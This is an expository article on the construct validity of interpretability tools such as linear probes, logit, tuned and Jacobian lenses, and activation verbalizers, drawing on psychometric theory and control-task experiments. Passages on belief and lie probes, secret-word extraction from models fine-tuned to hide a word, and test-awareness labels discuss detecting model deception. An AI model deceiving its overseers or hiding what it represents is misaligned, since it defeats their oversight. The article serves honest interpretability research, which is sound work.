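# Construct validity of learned readout tools for language models

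## Probes, lenses and the vocabulary of measurement

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute which word is likely to come next. A readout tool is any procedure that maps those activations to a report about a concept, for example that a word is a verb, that a review is negative, or that the model is keeping a particular word secret. The construct validity of a readout tool is how well evidence and theory support reading its output as a measure of the concept it names. The term comes from psychology, where testers want to measure traits such as anxiety or intelligence, which they cannot observe directly.

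Researchers train or fit most readout tools, which makes the tools' output ambiguous. A tool may report a concept because the model represents it, but also because the tool learned to guess, because the input text gives the answer away, or because something that usually accompanies the concept is present. The difference matters to anyone who audits a model with such a tool. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, warns that concept scores can pass accuracy checks while encoding attributes such as gender or religion.

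### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. The GPT-2 model that the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) examined in *interpreting GPT* has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers and 48 layers. Each layer takes in the vector, computes an update and adds it to what was there:

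$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $F_\ell$ is the computation of layer $\ell$ and $h_\ell$ is the vector that enters it. This vector, which each layer updates, is called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) compares it to a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer it holds little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer, the model multiplies it by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts those scores into probabilities.

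For most of the tools below, an activation is the residual stream at one layer and one token position. Training determined what its 1,600 numbers mean. Because nobody assigned those meanings, people need tools to read them. The target model is the model whose activations a tool reads.

### Three kinds of tool

A probe is a small supervised model that predicts a label from the target model's activations while the target model itself stays frozen. The simplest kind is linear. In the form that Hewitt and Liang (2019) use in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, it computes

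$$y \sim \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $A$ holds one row of weights for each possible label and $b$ holds one offset per label. Give it the activation for "walk" in some sentence and it returns a probability for "verb", another for "noun", and so on. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ until the correct labels score highly on examples that people have already labelled. All the probe's learning comes from those labels. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, date the heyday of this work to 2016–2019, when researchers compiled a rich catalogue of information that probes could extract. They add that one still has to think carefully about what the presence of information in a network permits anyone to conclude.

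A lens maps an intermediate activation to scores over the model's own vocabulary, so its output is a ranked list of tokens. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced, requires no training. It applies the model's unembedding matrix, normally used after the last layer, to activations from earlier layers. When GPT-2 processed "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens produced the continuation "oreceptor" at an early layer and converged on the correct "oregressive" at later layers.

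The logit lens works only to the extent that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. To correct for the mismatch, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, fitted one affine map (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) for each layer. Each map is trained to transform its layer's activations so that the unembedding matrix yields nearly the same scores as the model's final output. Belrose and colleagues argue that, because this training uses no human labels, it doesn't reward the lens for learning anything beyond what the model has learned, whereas training a probe on human labels does.

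The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues uses derivatives that measure how a small change in an activation at one layer affects the final-layer vectors at that position and all later ones. These derivatives form a matrix, called a Jacobian, which Gurnee and colleagues average over token positions and a thousand prompts to get one matrix per layer. The lens applies this matrix to an activation before the unembedding matrix turns it into tokens. When they asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the model counted to five, and the lens surfaced "halfway" and "done", words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens depends on which prompts go into the average, although it is not trained toward a target. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) cautions that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the individual Jacobians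 behind it.

A verbalizer is a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them in ordinary text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built a general-purpose verbalizer, which they call an activation oracle. The user writes a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive, preceded by placeholder tokens. The software adds the target model's activations to the oracle's residual stream at those tokens, and the oracle answers. They trained it on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no classification, and guessing the text just before or after the activations. They then tested it on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to play Taboo by hinting at a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent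 for the best earlier tool that looked at the model's internals.

Verbalizers can also be trained without labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) pair a model that turns an activation into text with another that tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The training score is how closely the rebuilt activation resembles the original, according to Anthropic's plain-language account, *natural language autoencoders*.

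A verbalizer is a whole language model, so it brings far more prior knowledge to the task than a probe does. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking a verbalizer which country Alice comes from. The verbalizer might find the country in the target model's activations, or it might find only the input text there, including Alice's name, and supply the country from its own knowledge. The user sees the same answer either way. A verbalizer can also fail to report information that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) separates the information present in an activation from an oracle's ability to put it into words, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

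### What 97 percent accuracy leaves open

Hewitt and Liang trained a linear probe to label words with one of 45 part-of-speech tags, using the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. After training on nearly 40,000 sentences, the probe correctly tagged 97.2 percent of words in text it had not trained on. This accuracy is a measure of decodability, which is how well a given class of tools can predict a concept's label from activations on held-out data.

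A linear probe's success could mean that ELMo represents parts of speech. The model would have used context to distinguish the noun "walk" in "a long walk" from the verb in "they walk", and encoded the distinction in a form that a linear probe can decode.

But most words take the same tag nearly every time they occur, so if the activation identifies the word, the probe can simply memorise each word's usual tag. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to match the vector for "walk" with "verb" without learning anything about the word's role in its sentence. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's context-free word vectors through a network with untrained weights and trained the same kind of probe on the output. It scored 96.3 percent. Judged by accuracy alone, what ELMo had learned from context added only 0.9 percentage points.

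A probe can also rely on cues that merely correlate with the right answer. Hewitt and Liang also trained a more flexible probe, a neural network with one hidden layer, which reached 97.3 percent accuracy. In a manual review of its errors, they found that it often tagged words like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, where the correct tag was singular. They suspect that the probe combined separate signals for being plural (the final "-s") and for being a name. If so, the probe constructed the distinction itself, and some of its accuracy comes from its own learning rather than from the model's representations.

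All of these can be true of the same probe, and the 97.2 does not show in what proportions. Hewitt and Liang's remedy is selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a matched task with random labels. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who introduced linear probes for image models, had compared them to thermometers placed throughout a network. Hewitt and Liang instead compared them to craftspeople, whose work depends on both their materials and their skill.

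### The terms, and where they come from

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how people came to trust the thermometer. At first, they could check it only against their sense of touch, which is a poor judge of temperature. The readings roughly agreed with touch but were more consistent. Different observers read the same value, and samples of one material melted at nearly the same point. The kinetic theory of heat later explained why. By then, disagreement with touch was no longer a reason to reject a thermometer. Human labels play the same role for a probe as touch did for the thermometer, because they are fallible but validation has to start from them.

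From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what a tester should investigate before publishing a test. Its main innovation was the term "construct validity". Cronbach and Meehl later described a construct as an attribute that the tester postulates and assumes is reflected in test performance, such as anxiety proneness. For a probe, the construct might be the target model's representation of part of speech.

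Their worked example shows when construct validity matters. Suppose a test, X, correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam (a correlation of 0 means no linear relation, 1 a perfect one). If the tester claims only that X correlates with sweating, no further evidence is needed. But if the tester calls X a measure of anxiety proneness, someone can reply that it measures academic aspiration, since ambitious students might also sweat over a failed exam. The tester then needs more evidence. Suppose X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class, vocational aim or values. These results fit the anxiety interpretation but are hard to explain if X measures aspiration.

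A probe's accuracy is comparable to a test's correlation with the outcome it predicts. Someone who only wants to sort reviews into positive and negative needs only that accuracy, just as an employer can use a block-moving test that predicts who will work well without caring about block-moving itself. To say that the probe measures how the model represents sentiment is a larger claim, and it can be true to a degree. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge, that correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two tests have in common, so at least 16 percent of the reliable variation in the creativity scores reflects something other than creativity. If the same test correlates .60 with a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, a tentative lower bound for creativity's share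 is 36 percent. Creativity would then account for between 36 and 84 percent of the reliable variation. That range is wide, but it is much more informative than calling the test "valid".

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results when repeated. Testers check this by giving a student the same test twice, or by comparing scores on one half of the items with scores on the other. Researchers can check a probe by refitting it on a different sample of training data and seeing whether the scores agree. Klein fitted every probe on three samples. Reliability is useful but easy to overrate, because a probe that had memorised a dictionary of tags would be almost perfectly reliable.

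*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) puts reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between methods as different as possible, which is called convergent evidence. The fraternity brothers' ratings supply some convergent evidence for test X, since watching a friend and scoring a questionnaire have little in common. For a language model, the counterpart would be a probe, a lens and a verbalizer that agree about when a concept is present. Their agreement is stronger evidence the more independent they are. Activation oracles are trained partly on sentiment classification, so an oracle and a probe trained on the same labelled reviews could agree because both learned the reviews' quirks.

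Discriminant evidence is evidence that a score does not vary with a different concept when the concept it is meant to measure is held fixed. Psychologists learned to ask for it partly because of a test of social intelligence that Robert Thorndike examined in 1936. One part of the test was meant to measure how well people recognise the mental states of others. In the figures that Campbell and Fiske reproduce, scores on that part correlated more strongly with three parts of a test of general mental alertness (.35, .35 and .47) than with two other parts of the social intelligence test, memory for names and faces (.23) and sense of humour (.31).

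Probe results can also have rival explanations of this kind. Among the biographies Klein used, 85 percent of surgeons are men and 91 percent of nurses are women. With equal numbers of each profession, a tool that detected only gender would name the occupation correctly 88 percent of the time. Gender is a nuisance here, meaning an attribute that is distinct from the target concept but may be correlated with it. Testing for a nuisance is easier with a model than it was for Thorndike with people. A researcher can change the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name in a surgeon's biography, run the model again, and see whether the "surgeon" score changes.

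Method variance is variation in scores that comes from the instrument or its training data rather than from the concept. In 1920 Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated .63 with ratings of their voice quality. The correlation probably came from the raters, who form a general impression of a person and let it influence every rating. Psychologists call this a halo effect. Similar effects in readout tools include a probe's reliance on word identity and a verbalizer's prior knowledge of Alice. Klein also found that when a nuisance variable correlated with the target in the training sample, probes came to rely on it, even if the two are unrelated in ordinary text.

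Two scores can correlate highly because the concepts they measure are alike or merely because the scores share a method. To tell these explanations apart, Campbell and Fiske required at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods, with all the correlations set out in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

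## Stating what the readout is supposed to measure

Suppose a linear probe on a language model's activations gives "Paris is the capital of France" a high score and "Penguins can fly" a low one. Its developers might report that the score predicts truth, that the model encodes truth, or that they can tell what the model believes. Each claim needs its own evidence. Validation therefore starts with writing down which claim is being made, preferably before seeing the results, because good results make it tempting to choose the strongest one.

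### Five claims about a truth probe

The claims run from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Rival explanation | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: the score predicts whether a statement is true | The match holds only for statements like those in the training set | Statements of other kinds |
| Readability: the activations carry truth in a form that linear probes can read | The probe learned the facts from its labels | Control tasks with random labels |
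| Addition: the model added this information and did not only copy the text | The wording gives the answer away | The same probe on the words alone, or on an untrained model |
| Use: later computation uses the information | The information sits there unused | Changing the activation and watching the output |
| Specificity: what the model uses is truth | The model uses something that usually accompanies truth | Cases where the two come apart |

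Even the claim that a probe predicts truth can be wrong. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a test of truth probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained. The probes were very accurate on their original datasets, which contained no negations. Herrmann and Levinstein then tested them on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, depending on the layer and the training method, which is about as accurate as guessing. This happened even though the training data included other negated sentences. The results still supported the narrower claim that the probes predicted the truth of affirmative sentences about common facts.

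Readability is a claim about the activations, and information theory puts a number on part of it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, starts from the mutual information between a label $Z$ and an activation $h$, which is the amount by which seeing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Nobody can compute it directly for a large model, but a probe gives a lower bound:

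$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid h) \ge H(Z) - L$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label before the activation is known, $H(Z\mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward, and $L$ is the probe's expected loss, which penalizes giving the correct label a low probability. If half the statements are true, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations contain at least 0.7 bits of information about whether a statement is true. Because this is only a lower bound, a high loss does not show that the information is missing.

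The bound also holds when a probe has memorised facts from its labels, much as a part-of-speech probe can memorise each word's usual tag. A readability claim therefore has to name a class of tools. An experiment can refute the claim that a linear probe can read truth at this layer, but it could rarely refute the claim that some tool can, because a sufficiently powerful tool could nearly always succeed.

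Claims about what the model adds to the text need careful wording. The model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot hold more information about the measured property than the text does. Processing can make that information easier to read. If a dataset's false statements came from swapping in random countries, for instance, odd word pairings might be enough to identify them before the model processes the text.

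Information can also be present without being used. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Someone navigating by the map does not use that information.

Specificity is the hardest claim to establish for truth, because builders of truth probes need settled, unambiguous facts to train on. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that on such facts many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by the scientific community. High accuracy can't separate them, as a small construction by Klein shows. Let $T$ be 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, let $N$ be 1 if the statement is also widely repeated, and compare two scores:

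$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N \quad (0 < \alpha < 1)$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the second score is 0 for an obscure falsehood, 0.5 for a popular falsehood, 1 for an obscure truth and 1.5 for a popular truth. Every truth still outranks every falsehood, so both scores separate true from false perfectly. Only the second score changes when a statement becomes more popular and its truth stays the same.

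The stronger of the five claims do not always imply the weaker ones. For example, a model can use a word's identity that it merely copied from the text, in which case the claim of use is true but the claim of addition is false. Someone defending a strong claim should therefore check which of the weaker ones it depends on.

### Harding's criteria for representation

Researchers often conclude from a probe's success that the model represents the concept. In machine learning, "representation" can mean any intermediate activation, which makes this conclusion trivial. Harding wants the stricter sense from the philosophy of cognitive science, in which a representation helps to explain why a system succeeds or fails at a task.

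Harding imagines BERT, a language model from 2018, judging "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher proposes that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. Testing that explanation requires knowing what it would mean for BERT to represent or misrepresent a word's part of speech. Harding gives three criteria for representing a property: the activations must carry information about it, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property.

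A probe that succeeds on held-out data satisfies the information criterion. To test the use criterion, the experimenter alters the activation so that probes for the property become less certain, while probes for every other property give nearly the same predictions. If the model's output then gets worse in the way expected from losing that property, the model was using the information. For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" might assign 99 percent probability to "is" and 1 percent to "are". If removing information about singular and plural changes these to 50 percent each, that is evidence of use. If the model instead assigns 99 percent to "was" and 1 percent to "were", its performance may have suffered, but it still favors the singular verb.

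Because nobody knows how the later layers decode an activation, Harding requires the change to show up in every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers, and suggests using only small or linear probes. The test for misrepresentation is similar but has the opposite aim. The experimenter pushes the activation for "waltzes" toward "noun" without changing its other properties. If BERT then rates the sentence as more grammatical, the original activation had misrepresented the word.

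Philosophers disagree about whether an account of representation needs a separate criterion for misrepresentation. One reason to include it is that information alone may leave no room for error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that, for Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. Herrmann and Levinstein call the criterion redundant for truth, since anything that represents truth could assign a statement the wrong truth value. Yetman omits it from four conditions meant to be jointly sufficient for representation: a state carries information about a feature, the system can use that information, this use enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

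The condition about "every other property" is the weakest point in Harding's scheme. No experimenter can train a probe for every property, and Harding presents the scheme as an ideal that real experiments approximate. Harding also accepts that when two properties are correlated in the training data, there may be no fact about which one the model represents. This is reasonable, but it means the criteria may not settle the question of specificity in the cases where people most want an answer.

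It is also hard to judge whether an output got "worse". Yetman argues against accounts that tie representation to success, because someone who consistently misreads a map will reliably get lost but is still using a map. A model that set out to deceive would be in a similar position. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that true beliefs help a deceiver as well as a truth-teller, but the two behave quite differently. An experimenter studying belief therefore has to know what the model is trying to do before calling an answer a failure, whereas for grammatical number the task is obvious.

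### Properties of the text and states of the model

Harding's criteria and Klein's experiments both concern properties of the input. Klein's experiments measure what a score tracks in the text, not what the model computes with it. Sentiment is a property of the input because people can label a restaurant review as positive or negative without consulting a model, and the label does not depend on which model reads the review.

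Belief, intent to deceive and awareness of being tested are states of the model, so researchers can't label them from the text alone. For example, one model may believe a statement that another believes is false. Researchers have to infer the labels, and every way of doing so relies on a proxy for the state.

To label data for a probe, researchers can use whether each statement is true, assuming the model knows. They can also use the model's answers. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) takes this behavioural approach, roughly defining a model as believing something if it consistently says so when asked directly. Or they can instruct a model to lie and label its answers as lies, but then the instruction is in the text, and a probe that detects the instruction will look like one that detects deceit. Prompts labelled "test" and "not a test" have the same problem, because the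 label describes the prompt and the model may not have recognised the prompt as a test.

A model's answers are especially poor labels for a probe meant to detect lying. If the model asserts something it takes to be false, the label records the assertion as a belief, so a probe that agreed perfectly with these labels would classify every lie as a belief.

Cronbach and Meehl faced the same difficulty with psychiatric ratings. They imagine a tester who treats counting the dots in a test figure as a sign of compulsive rigidity and checks this against a psychiatrist's judgement. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid, partly because he straightened a desk blotter. They conclude that counting dots may be as good, or as poor, a sample of rigidity as straightening blotters, so the psychiatrist's judgement isn't more trustworthy than the test just because it is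 called the criterion.

A mismatch between a belief probe and the label has at least three possible explanations: the probe is wrong, the model has a false belief, or the model is lying. Very close agreement is also a warning. Cronbach and Meehl expected intelligence test items to correlate with children's age, but they would have distrusted an item that correlated .95 with age in an elementary school. Likewise, a "belief" score that matched an encyclopedia even on subjects where the model is plainly ignorant would be measuring something other than the model's beliefs.

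Herrmann and Levinstein respond with four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means that the scores are correct on statements the model ought to know. Coherence means that the scores are consistent with logic and across rephrasings. It can be tested without knowing the right answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model should not strongly believe both. Uniformity means that the same way of decoding works across subjects, and the evidence here is discouraging. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found cases where truth seemed to lie along different directions in the activations even for affirmative and negative statements about cities. Use means that the model uses the representation as a belief when it produces text.

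None of these is enough alone. "Most Westerners believe this" can also be a coherent property, so a probe trained for coherence might find it. Use matters more here than it does for sentiment, because a "belief" that never influenced anything the model wrote would hardly count as one. But use is not sufficient either, because a model might represent what people commonly say and rely on that. *Are language models rational?* (2024) separates belief from other representational states by its standard of correctness, which is truth. A record of common opinion can be accurate even when the opinion is false, but a false belief is incorrect.

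### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what makes a measurement valid, and what a probe's builder has to show depends on which account they adopt. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts. The paper is about benchmark scores for abilities such as reasoning, so some of its arguments apply to probes better than others.

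Cronbach and Meehl held that to make clear what something is means to set out the laws in which it occurs, and they called this system of laws a nomological network. Some of the laws must involve things that people can observe, and the laws may be statistical. For a belief probe, the network might predict that the score falls when a statement is negated, rises when the prompt supplies good evidence, and agrees with the model's answers when the model has no reason to mislead. It should also predict where there is no relation, for instance between the score and the length of the sentence. If the predictions keep failing, the builder can't defend the claim by broadening the concept. Cronbach and Meehl took recurrent negative results as a sign that the construct was too loosely defined to yield verifiable inferences.

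Freiesleben prefers this account because it gives a concept content without first requiring proof that the concept exists inside the model. Its main difficulty is that one network may fit several concepts. Denny Borsboom argues that hardly any psychological term has a unique place in such a network, and "most people would accept this" could satisfy nearly every prediction just listed for belief. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks were sparse because it is hard to give the same people many tests, while researchers can run as many as they like on one model. Researchers could therefore build a dense network, but they may not do so. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, which leaves the construct validity of many popular measures unknown.

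*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) offers a much shorter definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Validation should therefore study how the attribute produces the score rather than how the attribute relates to other attributes. For a sentiment probe, it is fairly easy to establish that sentiment exists, and editing a review from positive to negative tests whether sentiment affects the score. For a belief probe, the builder would have to show that the model has beliefs and that changing one changes the score. Showing that the model uses the information is not quite the same, because that concerns how the activation affects the model's answer rather than how the belief affects the score.

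Freiesleben objects that it is hard to defend the existence of reasoning or morality as attributes inside a language model. This objection has less force against probes, because many of them target much narrower concepts, and Freiesleben grants that researchers have found mechanisms for some of these, such as particular places and addition. The more damaging problem for probes is that a score can have several causes. Klein tested probes for whether a restaurant review praised the service. Among probes within 0.01 of the best on a measure of ranking accuracy, rewriting the service sentiment always moved the score by roughly the full gap between the classes (.84 to 1.19 of it). Rewriting only the food sentiment moved the score by between −.10 and .89 of the gap. All these probes pass the causal condition because they respond to the service sentiment, but some respond almost as strongly to the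 food sentiment.

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane treated validity as a property of how people interpret and use a test score, rather than of the test itself. It depends on the evidence and assumptions that connect the score to that interpretation and use. The builder of a truth probe would have to defend the step from the labels to the score, from the training statements to new ones, from the score to what the model represents as true, and from there to a decision. The same probe could be good enough for choosing which answers a person should check but far too weak for concluding that the model lied.

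Critics, Borsboom among them, say that this makes validity so broad that it is hard to tell where anyone establishes it, because the consequences of using a test become part of the question. Freiesleben's main complaint is that the account offers little help in working out what the construct is. Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network behind them. Some writers accordingly treat the three accounts as complementary, and a builder can borrow from all of them. Written out that way, the claim for the truth probe might read:

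> A linear probe at one named layer of this model scores short factual statements, affirmative or negated, higher when the model treats them as true. We trained it on settled facts labeled from a reference work. Negating a statement should reverse its score. The score should follow the model's errors where the model departs from the reference work, and it should not change just because a statement is more popular. Changing the activations the probe reads should change the model's answers. Auditors may use the score to choose answers for human review, but not as proof that the model lied.

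A critic can test each sentence. If the score agrees with the reference work on questions that the model consistently gets wrong, and nothing suggests that the model is lying, the builder can claim only that the probe predicts truth.

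## Control tasks: testing whether the probe has learned the task

The linear probe that tagged 97.2 percent of words correctly may have done so largely by memorising each word's usual tag. Hewitt and Liang devised a way to measure how well such a probe can memorise. They train the same kind of probe on the same activations, but replace the real tags with random ones. Each word always gets the same random tag, so the probe can predict the tags only by memorising which one goes with each word.

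### Building a control task

To build a control task, the experimenter randomly draws one label for each word type ("walk" as a dictionary lists it), using the label frequencies in the real data. Every token of that type (each occurrence of "walk" in a text) gets that label in both the training and test text, regardless of its role in the sentence. The experimenter then trains a new probe of the same design on these labels. Selectivity is the real probe's held-out accuracy minus the new probe's held-out accuracy.

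A four-sentence corpus is enough to try this by hand: "The dog barked", "They walk", "We walk" and "The walk ended". Its ten tokens take three tags: 20 percent are nouns, 40 percent are verbs and 40 percent are other. A random draw with those frequencies might produce the labels in the last column.

| Word type | Real tags in the training text | Random label |
|---|---|---|
| the | other, other | verb |
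| dog | noun | other |
| barked | verb | verb |
| they | other | noun |
| we | other | other |
| walk | verb, verb, noun | other |
| ended | verb | noun |
| cat | does not occur | verb |

The test sentence is "The cat ended the walk". A probe that has only memorised each word's usual label scores 60 percent on the real tags. It gets "ended" and both tokens of "the" right, but it mislabels "walk" as a verb and guesses wrong on "cat", which wasn't in its training data. On the random labels it can look up every word except "cat", so it scores 80 percent, and its selectivity is −20 points.

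A probe that can read a word's grammatical role but can't tell one noun from another would get all five real tags right. On the control task, it could only learn which random label goes most often with each role, so it would score 60 percent, mostly because "the" is so common. Its selectivity would be 40 points.

The random draw is independent of the target model's training, so the model cannot have learned that "dog" goes with "other". The probe itself has to learn each word's label separately, since no rule connects them. It can't learn the label of a word that is missing from its training text, so its accuracy is limited to the share of test tokens whose type occurs in that text, here 80 percent, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

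Hewitt and Liang also built a control for syntax. In dependency edge prediction, a probe has to find the word that each word depends on. In "the dog barked", "dog" depends on "barked". For the control, they randomly gave each word type one of three behaviours, with equal probability: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. They didn't give each word type a fixed position because a position such as 9 doesn't exist in a five-word sentence. If "the" pointed to the first word, "ended" to the last, and "cat" and "walk" to themselves, the correct answers for "The cat ended the walk" would be positions 1, 2, 5, 1 and 5. These links need not form a proper syntax tree, because the evaluation scores each word separately.

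### What the controls showed about ELMo

ELMo is now an old model, but Hewitt and Liang's experiments on it are still the clearest demonstration of what probes can memorise. They compared linear probes with small neural networks that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For dependencies, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores each pair of words by multiplying their activations through a single matrix. All the figures below are percentages for ELMo's first layer, using probes with no added constraints.

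| Probe | Tags: real | Tags: control | Selectivity | Dependencies: real | Dependencies: control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The paper's running text gives the plain bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but its table of results shows that this figure belongs to a version trained with dropout.)

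Adding a hidden layer to the tagging probe improved it by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the random one. The small gain in tagging is therefore poor evidence about ELMo, because the probe also became far better at memorising. Even the linear probe learned most of the random labels. On the dependency task, the network with one hidden layer learned the random behaviours slightly better than it learned English syntax.

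Hewitt and Liang still concluded from the larger probes' results, despite their low selectivity, that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax. The neural networks found more dependencies than the bilinear probe did, and the one with two hidden layers kept some of its lead (92.8 percent against 91.0) after Hewitt and Liang adjusted both for selectivity. The figures of 26.0 for tags and 6.6 for dependencies are not comparable, because the control for tags has 45 possible labels and the control for dependencies has only three behaviours.

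Restricting the probes helped, but only with certain methods. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 left tagging accuracy at 97.2 percent and lowered control accuracy from 92.8 to 80.6, which raised selectivity to 16.6. A similar restriction on the linear probe raised its selectivity to 33.0. Training on fewer sentences also worked for tagging, consistent with the idea that learning a general rule takes fewer examples than memorizing a dictionary, but it greatly reduced accuracy on dependencies. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked best for dependencies. It raised the selectivity of the network with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2, while accuracy on the real task fell from 92.3 to 90.5 percent. Stopping training early did little for the tagging probes.

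Dropout, which sets a random share of a network's numbers to zero during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe at the time. At a rate of 40 percent, it helped the linear and bilinear probes but slightly lowered the selectivity of the tagging networks, from 4.5 to 4.1 with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 with two. A likely reason is that researchers use dropout to close the gap between accuracy on training text and accuracy on new text. A probe that memorizes each word's label has hardly any such gap, because new text consists mostly of the same words, but a very small hidden layer limits how many unrelated word-label pairs the probe can store.

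Selectivity also complicated a comparison between ELMo's layers. Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from the first layer than from the second, and Hewitt and Liang's linear probe did too, with 97.2 percent accuracy against 96.6. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. The probe's small lead in accuracy on the first layer may arise because that layer is closer to the input, where a word's identity may be easier to read. In a blog post about the work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt writes that the result "merely reopens the question" of which layer represents parts of speech better. The paper describes the second layer's higher selectivity as consistent across all probes, but it reports a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second for the bilinear dependency probe.

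### Is the control score really the probe's own work?

Hewitt and Liang describe the control task as one that only the probe can learn. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a problem with this assumption in *Probing via Prompting*, while trying to build a probe that learns as little as possible by itself. They gave GPT-2 a sentence followed by one word from it, and recorded the tag symbol to which the model assigned the highest probability of coming next. They trained only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens in front of the text, rather than a classifier on GPT-2's activations.

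The prefix did seem to learn little. With random weights in GPT-2, prompting tagged 13.14 percent of words correctly, barely more than the 12.58 percent from always choosing the most common tag. A linear probe on the same random network reached 38.84 percent. With the trained GPT-2, prompting reached 94.28 percent and beat both ordinary probes. The control task results, however, contradicted the impression that the prefix learns little.

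| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Control, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Control, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 7.66 |
| Network with hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 35.76 |

Prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, so Li and colleagues questioned the control. All three methods' control scores dropped when they replaced the trained GPT-2 with the random one, whereas scores that depended only on the probe would have stayed the same.

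The score depends on both the probe and the activations, although GPT-2 did not store the random labels. The probe needs a word's identity to look up its label, and GPT-2's training produced activations from which that identity is easy to recover. Hewitt and Liang use the same fact to explain the difference between ELMo's layers. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing probes on the same activations. A difference in selectivity between two layers or two models could come from how well each represents the property or from how easily a probe can recover the word's identity from it.

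Subtracting control-task accuracy from task accuracy also doesn't separate the probe's contribution from the model's. In the toy corpus, the probe that read only grammar scored 60 percent on the control task without any dictionary. Barez and colleagues go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

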